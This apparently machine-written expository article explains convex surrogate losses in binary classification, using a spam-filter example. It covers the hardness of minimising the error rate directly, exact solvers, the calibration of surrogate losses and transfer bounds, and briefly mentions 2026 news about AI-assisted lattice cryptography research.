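# Convex surrogate losses in classification, and why they are easier to train on than the error rate

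## The error rate and the losses used in its place

In machine learning, binary classification is the task of giving each input one of two labels, such as spam or not spam. A program learns the task from examples that people have already labelled, and its users judge it by its error rate, the share of new inputs it labels wrongly. Training is almost never a direct search for the settings that make the fewest errors. The standard methods minimise a different function of the examples, called a surrogate loss, and of two classifiers, the one with the lower surrogate loss can have the higher error rate. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, remarks that the count of errors is the intuitive thing to train on, since the finished classifier is judged by it. But the count is hard to compute with because it is neither convex nor continuous.

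### Scores, margins and risk

Take a spam filter. The label y is +1 for spam and -1 for ordinary mail, and x stands for whatever features of a message the filter has access to. Most classifiers first compute a real number f(x), the score, and then predict its sign. Suppose the filter computes

f(x) = 1.5 × (number of links) - 2 × (1 if the sender is in the address book, otherwise 0) - 1.

A stranger's message with two links scores 2, one with a single link scores 0.5, and one with no links scores -1. The filter marks the first two as spam and lets the last one through.

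The margin m = y f(x) is the true label times the score. If all three messages are spam, their margins are the same as their scores, 2, 0.5 and -1. If all three are ordinary mail, the signs flip. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and the larger it is, the further the score would have to move to change the prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 when m > 0, so a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake.

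The risk of a score function is its expected loss over the data distribution, and the error rate is the risk under the 0-1 loss. We can't compute a risk exactly because we don't know the distribution of next month's mail, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over n labelled messages.

Even the best possible spam filter makes mistakes, because the features do not always determine the label. Let η(x) be the probability that a message with features x is spam (y = +1). Suppose that 60% of mail comes from known senders (η = 0.05), 30% comes from strangers and contains links (η = 0.9), and 10% comes from strangers and contains no links (η = 0.4). The best possible rule predicts spam when η(x) is above 1/2. It errs on 5% of the first group, 10% of the second and 40% of the third, which makes 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 10% of all mail. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error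 rate that any classifier can reach with these features. A filter that marks every stranger's message as spam errs on 12% of all mail, so its excess error is 2 percentage points.

The excess is usually the fairer measure. Lin, following an argument by the statistician Wenxin Jiang, points out that an error rate of 0.2 can be excellent when the two classes overlap heavily and very poor when a line almost separates them.

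### Five surrogate losses

A margin loss φ(m) depends on an example only through its margin m. Here are the five most common, with their values for the three spam messages above.

| Loss | φ(m) | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 - m) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 - m)² | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(-m)) | 0.127 | 0.474 | 1.313 |
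| Exponential | exp(-m) | 0.135 | 0.607 | 2.718 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.731 |

In the middle column of values, the filter classifies the message correctly and the 0-1 loss is zero, but every surrogate loss is positive. Under the hinge and squared hinge, a correct example adds to the loss until its margin reaches 1. The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so training can always lower them a little by increasing the margins of correct examples. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, note that this continues even after the training error has reached zero. The sigmoid loss also never reaches zero, but it levels off at both ends, so messages with m = -10 and m = -11 have nearly the same loss, much as they do under the 0-1 loss.

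The square loss (1 - m)², borrowed from regression, behaves worse on correct examples because it is zero at m = 1 and then rises again. A message classified correctly with m = 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a message classified wrongly with m = -1. Friedman and colleagues found that the square loss worked quite well in practice but that losses which always decrease as m grows did better, and they attribute the difference to this rise.

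The hinge, squared hinge and exponential losses lie on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere. The logistic loss with the natural logarithm does not, since it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at m = 0. Some papers, including *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), therefore use the base-2 logarithm, which raises the value at zero to 1. This multiplies the empirical risk by a constant and does not change its minimiser.

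Because the hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, an average hinge loss of 0.05 on a set of messages means that at most 5% of them have the wrong label. Lin proves that the hinge is the tightest convex upper bound on the 0-1 loss. At any point on the graph of a convex function, some line touches the graph and never rises above it. A decreasing convex loss that is at least 1 at m = 0 is therefore at least 1 - am for some a ≥ 0. Since the loss is also never negative, it is at least max(0, 1 - am), which is the hinge loss with the score multiplied by a.

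But Lin also rightly objects that being an upper bound cannot explain why these losses work, because minimising a loose upper bound is a different problem from minimising the error rate itself. Suppose two filters classify the same ten messages. Filter A gives nine of them a margin of 1 and the tenth a margin of -9, for an average hinge loss of 1 and an error rate of 10%. Filter B gives six a margin of 0.5 and four a margin of -0.1, for an average hinge loss of 0.74 and an error rate of 40%. Training on the hinge loss would therefore select B over A, even though B has the higher error rate.

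### What convexity provides

A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The 0-1 loss is not convex, because the line from m = -1 (loss 1) to m = 1 (loss 0) has height 0.75 at m = -0.5, where the loss is still 1. The sigmoid loss is not convex either. The line joining its points at m = -4 and m = 0 has height 0.74 at m = -2, where the loss is 0.88. The other four losses in the table are convex.

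What matters for training is the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, since these are what the algorithm adjusts. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the margin of example i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), which is a linear function of w and b. Take two settings of the weights under which example i has margins m and m′, and mix them in proportions t and 1 - t. The margin mixes in the same proportions, so for a convex φ

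φ(t m + (1 - t) m′) ≤ t φ(m) + (1 - t) φ(m′).

Averaging this inequality over all the examples gives the same inequality for the empirical risk, which is therefore convex in the weights. This argument requires the score to be linear in the weights. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give convexity as the reason for replacing the 0-1 loss, which is intractable to minimise directly for many classes of functions.

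Convexity helps because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose w is a local minimum of a convex function F, and let v be any other point. A small step that covers a fraction t of the distance from w to v cannot lower F. By convexity, the value after the step is at most (1 - t)F(w) + tF(v). So F(w) ≤ (1 - t)F(w) + tF(v), which rearranges to F(w) ≤ F(v).

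A small case with one adjustable weight makes this concrete. Keep the filter's other numbers fixed and vary only the weight w on links. The training set is three messages from strangers with one link each, two of them spam and one ordinary. The score of each is w - 1, so the total hinge loss is

2 max(0, 2 - w) + max(0, w).

As w increases, this falls with slope -2 until w = 0, falls with slope -1 until w = 2, and then rises with slope +1. An algorithm that follows the slope downward from any starting point ends at w = 2, with one message wrong, the fewest possible here. The number of errors is 2 for every w below 1 and 1 for every w above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump and can't be used to decide which way to move w.

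At w = 2 the total hinge loss has a kink, so it has no single slope there. It has subgradients instead, which are the slopes of lines that touch a convex function at a point and never go above it. At this kink, every slope from -1 to +1 is a subgradient. A convex function has a global minimum at a point exactly when zero is a subgradient there, so w = 2 minimizes the total hinge loss. Bubeck stresses how unusual it is that a slope at one point gives a lower bound on a convex function everywhere.

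A function is smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient changes at a rate of at most some constant β. Smoothness affects how fast gradient methods converge. The logistic loss is smooth because its slope, -1/(1 + exp(m)), never changes faster than 1/4 per unit of margin. The squared hinge is also smooth, with β = 2. The hinge is not, because its slope jumps from -1 to 0 at m = 1. The exponential loss is differentiable but not smooth, because its slope changes faster and faster as m becomes more negative and no single β covers the whole line.

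### Where the standard losses came from

None of the three best-known losses began as an attempt to find a good convex replacement for the error count.

The logistic loss has the longest history. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) traces the logistic function to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who published it between 1838 and 1847 as a model of population growth. In 1944 the statistician Joseph Berkson proposed it for bio-assay, where it gives the probability that a dose kills an organism. David Cox's papers from 1958 onwards and his 1969 textbook spread its use to yes-or-no outcomes in general, and routines for fitting it by maximum likelihood probably first reached commercial software in 1977. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label that occurred. If the probability of spam is 1/(1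 + exp(-f(x))), then the label that occurred has probability 1/(1 + exp(-m)), and the loss is ln(1 + exp(-m)). Logistic regression picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, so it minimises the average logistic loss.

The hinge loss is used in the support vector machine, which looks for the linear boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The original 1992 version worked only on data that such a boundary could separate without error. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, removed this restriction by giving each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 and requiring only that its margin mᵢ be at least 1 - ξᵢ. The smallest slack that satisfies this is max(0, 1 - mᵢ). They wanted few training errors, so they began with the sum of the slacks, each raised to a small power, which is close to the number of examples with a margin below 1. They noted that minimising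 the number of errors is in general NP-complete (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), so they set the power to 1. The sum is then the total hinge loss.

F. W. Smith had already used slack variables in the 1960s, according to the University of Bristol's *Further Reading*, a companion page to a textbook on support vector machines. The name "hinge" has a separate origin. In 1998 Gentile and Warmuth, in *Linear Hinge Loss and Average Margin*, used "linear hinge loss" for max(0, -m) in the present notation, which has its kink at the decision threshold and is zero for every correct example. They obtained it as a limit of the logistic regression loss. The squared hinge is a common variant in support vector machines.

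The exponential loss, exp(-m), came after the algorithm that minimises it. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced AdaBoost in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. AdaBoost trains a sequence of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer introduced exp(-m) in 1998 as a differentiable upper bound on the error, and Friedman and colleagues then showed that AdaBoost minimises the average of exp(-m) one stage at a time. At each round, an example's weight is proportional to its current exponential loss, and a new classifier with weighted error rate e gets the coefficient ½ ln((1 - e)/e) in the vote, the value that lowers the total loss most. The combined score is linear in these coefficients, so for a fixed set of simple classifiers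 the loss is convex in them.

Losses shaped like the sigmoid also appeared in boosting. Lin describes a proposal by Llew Mason and colleagues to use 1 - tanh(λm), which is twice the sigmoid loss at margin 2λm. The same group had earlier proposed smooth functions that follow the 0-1 loss closely, but these were awkward to minimise, and the group used a piecewise linear function for computation.

### Three separate questions

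A loss can be easy to train on but a poor guide to accuracy, or a good guide but hard to train on, so it helps to consider the two problems separately.

An algorithm can minimise a convex loss when the score is linear, and the number of steps T depends on properties such as smoothness. The sigmoid loss can closely resemble the 0-1 loss, but it is not convex, so this guarantee does not apply.

With unlimited data and complete freedom in choosing the score function, minimising a surrogate should produce a good classifier. The score with the lowest surrogate risk should be positive wherever η(x) is above 1/2 and negative wherever it is below. Surrogates with this property are called calibrated. Whether a surrogate is calibrated depends on the shape of φ, not on the algorithm used to minimise it.

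Real training can lose accuracy because it stops short of the minimum, uses only n examples and searches a limited family of models. Bartlett and colleagues separate the error due to the surrogate from the errors due to the finite sample and the limited family. Controlling the surrogate error requires a transfer bound, an inequality that turns excess surrogate risk into a limit on the excess error. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, that limit might be 0.01 with one loss and 0.14 with another. Researchers are still designing losses with this limit in mind, as in *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026).

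## Why the error rate is hard to minimise directly

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly moving the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss is the error rate, the weights never move, and four training examples on a line show why.

### Four points on a line

Suppose there are four training examples at x = 0, 4, 6 and 10, with labels +1, -1, -1 and +1. The classifier uses the score f(x) = x - θ and predicts +1 to the right of the threshold θ, which is the only parameter to train.

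| Threshold θ | Wrong predictions at x = | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 4, 6 | 50% |
| between 0 and 4 | 0, 4, 6 | 75% |
| between 4 and 6 | 0, 6 | 50% |
| between 6 and 10 | 0 | 25% |
| above 10 | 0, 10 | 50% |

The error rate is a step function of θ, as it was of the weight on links in the spam filter. Each gradient descent update subtracts the step size times the slope from θ. At θ = 2 the slope is zero, so θ stays at 2 no matter how many updates we run.

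A prediction changes only when a score crosses zero, and scores change continuously with the weights, so a small enough change in the weights alters no prediction unless some score is exactly zero. The gradient of the error rate is therefore zero everywhere it exists, as He and Little (2023) note in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, and adding features does not change this.

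The examples divide the space of weights into a finite number of regions, each with a constant error rate, so minimising the error rate means finding the best region. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a linear classifier can label n examples with d features, provided the examples have no special alignment. The number is 2 × [C(n-1, 0) + C(n-1, 1) + ... + C(n-1, d)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 8 labellings for four points on a line and about 35 trillion for a hundred examples with ten features.

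### Worst-case hardness

Even with trillions of regions, the best one is easy to find when the data is linearly separable. Requiring every example to have a positive margin gives a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. When every linear classifier makes some mistakes, these inequalities have no solution, and finding the best region becomes hard.

Here "efficiently" means in polynomial time, or in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A yes-or-no problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time and a polynomial-time method for the problem would give one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked that fast. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for either kind, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

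Johnson and Preparata's *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* gave an early proof that finding the hemisphere containing the most of n points on a sphere is NP-complete when n and the dimension d can both grow. The question came from political science, where each point represents a voter's preferences on d issues and the hemisphere's axis is a position that a majority is likely to support. It is the same problem as finding the linear classifier (without a constant term) that makes the fewest mistakes. If we multiply each example's features by its label, the margin of example i becomes w·(yᵢxᵢ), which is positive exactly when yᵢxᵢ lies in the hemisphere around w. The hard cases in the proof use only the coordinates -4, -2, -1, 0, 1 and 4, so the difficulty does not come from large or very precise numbers.

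An approximate answer might be good enough, but Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994), in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*, showed that this is hard too. They started from the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of every set on a list. For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the answer is the single element 2. Their construction turns each element into a positive example and each of these sets into two negative ones:

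- elements 1, 2 and 3 become (1,0,0,1,0,0), (0,1,0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,0,0,1);
- the set {1, 2} becomes (1,1,0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,1,0);
- the set {2, 3} becomes (0,1,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,1,1).

The examples for elements 1 and 2 add up to the same vector as the two examples for the set {1, 2}, so any linear score has the same total over both pairs. It can't be positive on both positive examples and negative on both negative ones, so each set forces at least one mistake. The score 0.5 - x₂ - x₅ makes only one mistake, on element 2, which covers both sets. In general, the minimum number of mistakes equals the size of the smallest hitting set. Finding a hitting set within any constant factor of the smallest is NP-hard, so finding a linear classifier within any constant factor of the fewest mistakes is NP-hard too. For learning from random examples, Höffgen and colleagues need the slightly stronger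 assumption that even efficient randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems (RP ≠ NP).

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier (halfspace) that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even if some linear classifier is right on a fraction 1 - ε. With ε = 0.01, this means that even when the best classifier is right 99% of the time, no efficient method can guarantee 51% unless P = NP. No theorem of this kind could go below one half, because either a classifier or its reverse is always right on at least half of the examples.

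The one half arises because the proof replaces each linear equation with two inequalities, and a solution that misses the equation by a wide margin still satisfies one of them. One inequality requires that a quantity is not far below zero, and the other that it is not far above. Feldman and colleagues start from systems of equations where it is hard to satisfy even a small fraction of the equations, although some solution satisfies nearly all of them. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same gap, and their result holds even when every feature is 0 or 1.

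All of these theorems are about methods that output a linear classifier, but a spam filter could just as well use a polynomial or a neural network. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) removes this restriction, under a different assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The assumption is that no algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, or find a full set of short independent vectors, even to within a polynomial factor, in sub-exponential time (for example, 2^√k steps in k dimensions). This is a stronger assumption than ruling out polynomial time. Cryptographers often base encryption on the hardness of the same problems. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a predictor of any form with an error rate below 1/2 - 1/poly(d), meaning better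 than chance by more than a vanishing amount. This holds even if the best linear classifier has an error rate as low as exp(-(log d)^(1-c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1, which tends to zero as d grows.

In Tiegel's hard data, the inputs follow a normal distribution along every direction except a secret one, along which they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers whose labels alternate between +1 and -1. Anyone who knows this direction can label almost every point correctly with a polynomial that changes sign between layers. A polynomial is a linear function of its monomials (x₁², x₁x₂ and so on), so a linear classifier with the monomials as features does equally well. Without the direction, the data is hard to distinguish from normally distributed inputs with random labels. An efficient learner that beat chance on the data would distinguish the two. There are far more monomials than input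 variables, so a running time that is polynomial in the number of monomials is sub-exponential in the number of variables, and the learner would solve the lattice problems in sub-exponential time.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has refuted P ≠ NP, but new work bearing on the lattice assumption appeared this year. In April, Huang and Juba (2026) wrote in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that it was still widely believed that no sub-exponential algorithm solves learning with errors, a closely related problem about noisy linear equations. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on two encryption standards. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*,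 the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

Two days later the US National Security Agency asked the operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption sooner, and rumours spread that no encryption was safe. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said the agency was referring to separate weaknesses. By 5 December nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use. That is evidence for Tiegel's assumption but does not prove it, because an attack can run in sub-exponential time and still be far too slow to break real encryption.

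### What the theorems leave open

A worst-case hardness theorem means that every efficient method fails on some data, but that data may look nothing like hospital records or mail server logs. Several kinds of data are provably easier.

Efficient learning is possible in some special cases. One is separable data, and Tiegel notes that efficient learning remains possible when the best error rate is of order (log d)/d, where d is the input dimension. Another is random label noise, in which each label of a separable problem flips with the same probability. Avrim Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in the 1990s. The case where the flipping probability varies from input to input, and is known only to be at most some q < 1/2, stayed open for much longer. Even with q = 1%, nobody could efficiently reach 49% error for a simple class of rules. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and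 Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to an error rate of q. It minimises a convex loss, keeps the predictions whose scores are far from zero, and repeats this on the remaining inputs.

Assumptions about the inputs help only to a limited extent. If the d-dimensional inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, an algorithm by Adam Kalai and colleagues comes within ε of the best linear classifier's error rate in time d^O(1/ε²). This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100. Tiegel shows that no algorithm is much faster under the lattice assumption. Efficient algorithms can reach a constant multiple of the best error rate on Gaussian inputs, but Huang and Juba prove that they can't come within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best rate for any c > 0, if the learning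 with errors problem is hard enough.

The number of features, d, matters most in practice. Johnson and Preparata gave an algorithm that takes about n^(d-1) log n steps for n training examples, which is polynomial for any fixed d, and they recommended it for d up to about 4.

### Exact solvers

He and Little's incremental cell enumeration algorithm is an advance in exact search. An optimal boundary can slide until it passes through d of the examples without changing any other prediction, so the algorithm only has to try the boundary through every choice of d examples. In the four-point problem, this means placing θ at 0, 4, 6 and 10. At θ = 6, the only mistake among the other three points is at x = 0, and moving θ slightly to the right gets x = 6 correct as well, for an error rate of 25%.

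With n examples and d features, there are C(n, d) boundaries to try, and counting the mistakes of each takes about n steps, so the running time grows as n^(d+1). Measurements by He and Little gave exponents of 2.0, 3.1, 4.1 and 4.9 for one to four features, close to the predicted d+1. With 150 examples and three features, the worst case takes 1.2 seconds. They extrapolate that an earlier branch-and-bound method, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that can't beat the best answer so far, would need about 300 years. But with a hundred examples and ten features, there are 17 trillion boundaries to try.

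The other exact approach is mixed-integer programming, which optimises under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each example gets a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and its margin must satisfy mᵢ ≥ 1 - K zᵢ for some large constant K. Setting zᵢ = 1 allows a mistake on example i, so minimising the sum of the zᵢ minimises the number of mistakes. A solver usually begins by letting each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1. The smallest allowed value is then max(0, 1 - mᵢ)/K, so this relaxed problem minimises the total hinge loss divided by K. When K is large, its optimum is a very weak lower bound on the number of mistakes, and the solver has to tighten the bound by fixing the variables one at a time.

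He and Little found that the solver GLPK beat branch-and-bound on small problems with three features but did not finish the larger ones within three hours. GLPK is free software, and they did not time a commercial solver such as Gurobi, so mixed-integer programming can probably do better than these results.

They also compared the exact answer with convex training on six real data sets, using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives percentage error rates on the training data, then on the held-out data.

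| Examples | Features | Exact | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 | 2 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| 283 | 3 | 22.7 / 25.6 | 27.8 / 28.8 | 27.6 / 27.7 |
| 975 | 3 | 5.5 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 5.9 / 6.3 |
| 502 | 4 | 20.5 / 25.9 | 25.0 / 27.3 | 23.9 / 26.7 |
| 72 | 5 | 18.3 / 38.7 | 28.1 / 40.0 | 23.5 / 41.3 |
| 89 | 6 | 4.5 / 16.7 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 9.0 / 17.8 |

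The exact classifier always does best on the training data, by up to 10 points, because it minimises the training error. On held-out data it beats the support vector machine by only 0.4 to 3 points, and on the set with 89 examples it does worse. He and Little conclude that exact solutions need not overfit. The table supports this, but on the smaller sets the results vary more between folds than between methods. For larger datasets, with up to 51,433 examples or 27 features, they had to discard most of the examples by repeated sampling, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Even the exact algorithm uses the support vector machine's classifier as its first candidate.

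### Smoothing the steps

One compromise is to replace the jump in the 0-1 loss with a slope. The ramp loss, min(1, max(0, 1 - m)), does this by capping the hinge loss at 1. The sigmoid loss uses a smooth curve and is calibrated. Both have useful gradients near the threshold, but they are still flat or nearly flat far from it.

The total ramp loss on the four points is 2 for every θ below -1. It rises to 3, where it stays from θ = 0 to 4, then falls to 2, where it stays from 5 to 6, and reaches its minimum of 1 between 7 and 9. Gradient descent started at θ = 2 does not move, because the loss is flat there, and three of the four examples remain misclassified. Started at θ = -0.5, it moves left to -1 and stops at a local minimum with two examples misclassified.

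The sigmoid loss is never exactly flat, but gradient descent on it can still fail or be very slow. Its total on the four points is lowest at about θ = 8.1, where it is 1.26. Descent from any start below about θ = 1.9 moves left, away from this minimum. From θ = 1, it drifts towards minus infinity while the total approaches 2. Descent from θ = 20 moves towards the minimum, but the slope there is about 0.00004, and with a step size of 1 it takes more than 20,000 steps to reach θ = 10. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the sigmoid a closer match to the 0-1 loss but also flattens its plateaus further.

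With many features, the difficulty is again provable. *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* covers a model that passes a linear score through a sigmoid and is trained on squared error against labels of 0 or 1. For one example, this error is the square of the sigmoid loss. Finding weights whose total squared error is within 1 of the lowest possible value is NP-hard, and the same holds with a ramp in place of the sigmoid. Both functions are continuous, so the hardness can't come from the jump alone.

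### What convex training guarantees instead

The total hinge loss on the four points falls until θ = 5, stays at 8 until θ = 7, and then rises, so small enough downhill steps from any starting point lead to the minimum. Descent from the left stops at θ = 5 with two examples wrong, and descent from the right stops at θ = 7 with one wrong, although the hinge loss is the same at both.

For a linear model and a convex loss with bounded slopes, gradient methods can bring the empirical surrogate risk as close as desired to its lowest value on any data set, and bounds on the features and weights determine in advance how many steps are enough. No comparable guarantee is known for the error rate, and if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient method can have one for every data set.

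Minimising a convex surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate only under further conditions. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) prove in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that, for any convex loss, some data sets have a linear classifier that makes very few mistakes, while the one that minimises the loss misclassifies nearly every example. For the hinge loss, the error rate can be bounded if all scores lie between -B and B and some linear classifier has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the examples. Each exceptional example then has a hinge loss of at most B + 1 and the others have none, so this classifier's average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average is no higher, and since the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. With ν = 1%, the bound is 10% when B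 = 9, but 100% when B = 99, which guarantees nothing.

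## When the best surrogate score gives the best classifier

The bound on the hinge loss's error rate depends on the data and on the range of the scores. Calibration is the property that the best surrogate score has the right sign. It doesn't require a condition on the data or on the range of the scores, but we do assume that f can be any function of x and that we know the data distribution, so we can minimise the surrogate risk itself instead of an average over n examples.

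### One input at a time

If f can be any function, we can choose the score at each input separately. Fix one input x and write η for η(x). If the score is a, the margin is a when the label is +1, which has probability η, and -a when the label is -1. The expected loss at this input, called the conditional risk, is

C(a) = η φ(a) + (1 - η) φ(-a).

The surrogate risk is the average of C over all inputs, so it is lowest when the score at every input minimises C there.

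For the hinge loss and a score a between -1 and 1, C(a) = η(1 - a) + (1 - η)(1 + a) = 1 - (2η - 1)a. This is a straight line that decreases with a if η > 1/2 and increases if η < 1/2. Above a = 1 only the second term is left, and C rises as a increases. Below a = -1 only the first term is left, and C rises as a decreases. The best score is therefore 1 if η > 1/2 and -1 if η < 1/2. For the smooth losses, we find the best score by setting the slope of C to zero. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) lists the results. The table applies them to the three groups of mail in the spam example: known senders (η = 0.05), strangers without links (0.4) and strangers with links (0.9).

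| Loss | Best score | η = 0.05 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign of 2η - 1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | 2η - 1 | -0.9 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 - η)) | -1.47 | -0.20 | 1.10 |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 - η)) | -2.94 | -0.41 | 2.20 |

In every row, the score is positive only for strangers with links, so all four losses give the best possible filter, which has the Bayes error of 10%.

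Let H(η) be the lowest conditional risk that any score can reach, and H⁻(η) the lowest for a score that is zero or has the wrong sign. A surrogate is calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2. For known senders under the hinge loss, H is 0.1 and H⁻ is 1, so a filter that gives their mail a score with the wrong sign has a conditional risk at least 0.9 above the minimum. Lin called the same property Fisher consistency.

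### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there.

To see why this is enough, we can look at the slope of C at a = 0, which is ηφ′(0) - (1 - η)φ′(0) = (2η - 1)φ′(0). If η > 1/2, the slope is negative, so some small positive score has a lower conditional risk than 0. Since C is convex, it never goes below its tangent line at 0, which is above C(0) to the left of 0. Every negative score is therefore worse than 0, which is worse than some positive score. For η < 1/2, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

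Suppose that φ has a kink at 0. Just to the left of 0 it falls with steepness l, and just to the right with a smaller steepness r. Raising the score from 0 to a small positive a lowers the first term of C by about ηra and raises the second by about (1 - η)la. This reduces C only if η > l/(l + r). Lowering the score below 0 reduces C only if η < r/(l + r). For every η between these two values, the best score is 0.

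Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a loss whose best score does not always determine the best label: φ(m) = exp(-2m) for m ≤ 0 and exp(-m) for m > 0. Its steepness at 0 is 2 on the left and 1 on the right, so the best score is 0 for every η from 1/3 to 2/3. At η = 0.4, the conditional risk is 1 at a score of 0, 1.03 at -0.1 and 1.09 at 0.1. An input with η = 0.6 also gets a score of 0. Any label we assign to a score of 0 is therefore the less likely one for one of these two inputs, where the error rate is 60% instead of 40%.

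This loss is not calibrated, even though it is strictly convex, always decreasing and an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. However, Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated loss becomes an upper bound on the 0-1 loss when multiplied by a large enough constant.

The linear hinge loss max(0, -m) is an extreme case, with l = 1 and r = 0, so its best score is 0 for every η strictly between 0 and 1. Squaring the loss removes the kink at m = 0 but makes the slope there zero, and the best score is still 0.

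The ordinary hinge loss also has a kink, which determines the best score in the same way. C bends at a = 1, because of φ(a), and at a = -1, because of φ(-a). The best score is always at one of these bends, and both have a sign. When the kink of φ is at 0, both bends are at a = 0, the only score without a sign.

The theorem also applies to the square loss (1 - m)², whose slope at 0 is -2. This loss is calibrated, with the same best score 2η - 1 as the squared hinge, even though it penalises large positive margins.

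### From surrogate risk to error rate

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so we also need to know how much excess error can remain when the excess surrogate risk is small. Zhang proved a bound on the excess error proportional to a power of the excess surrogate risk. Bartlett and colleagues then found the best possible relation, using a function ψ computed from φ.

From here on, θ = |2η - 1|, which is 0 when both labels are equally likely and 1 when the label is certain. A classifier that predicts the less likely label at x is wrong with probability max(η, 1 - η) instead of min(η, 1 - η), and the difference is θ. The excess error is therefore the average over all inputs of θ where the classifier predicts the less likely label and 0 elsewhere. The filter that marks every stranger's message as spam predicts the less likely label only for strangers' messages without links, which make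 up 10% of the mail and have θ = 0.2. Its excess error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, as before.

The wrong sign also increases the surrogate risk, and ψ(θ) is the smallest possible increase at an input with a given θ. For a convex calibrated loss, no score of the wrong sign is better than 0, where the conditional risk is φ(0). So

ψ(θ) = φ(0) - H((1 + θ)/2).

This is zero at θ = 0. It is also convex, because C is linear in η for a fixed score, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

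The transfer bound is

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk,

and it holds for every distribution and every score function. The proof has three steps.

1. The excess error is an average, and for a convex function, ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ (Jensen's inequality). Since ψ(0) = 0, inputs with the right sign contribute nothing. So ψ(excess error) is at most the average of a quantity that equals ψ(θ) at inputs with the wrong sign and 0 elsewhere.
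2. At an input with the wrong sign, the conditional risk is above its minimum by at least ψ(θ), by the definition of ψ.
3. At an input with the right sign, the conditional risk is above its minimum by at least zero. Averaging these differences over all inputs gives the excess surrogate risk, which is therefore at least as large as the average in step 1.

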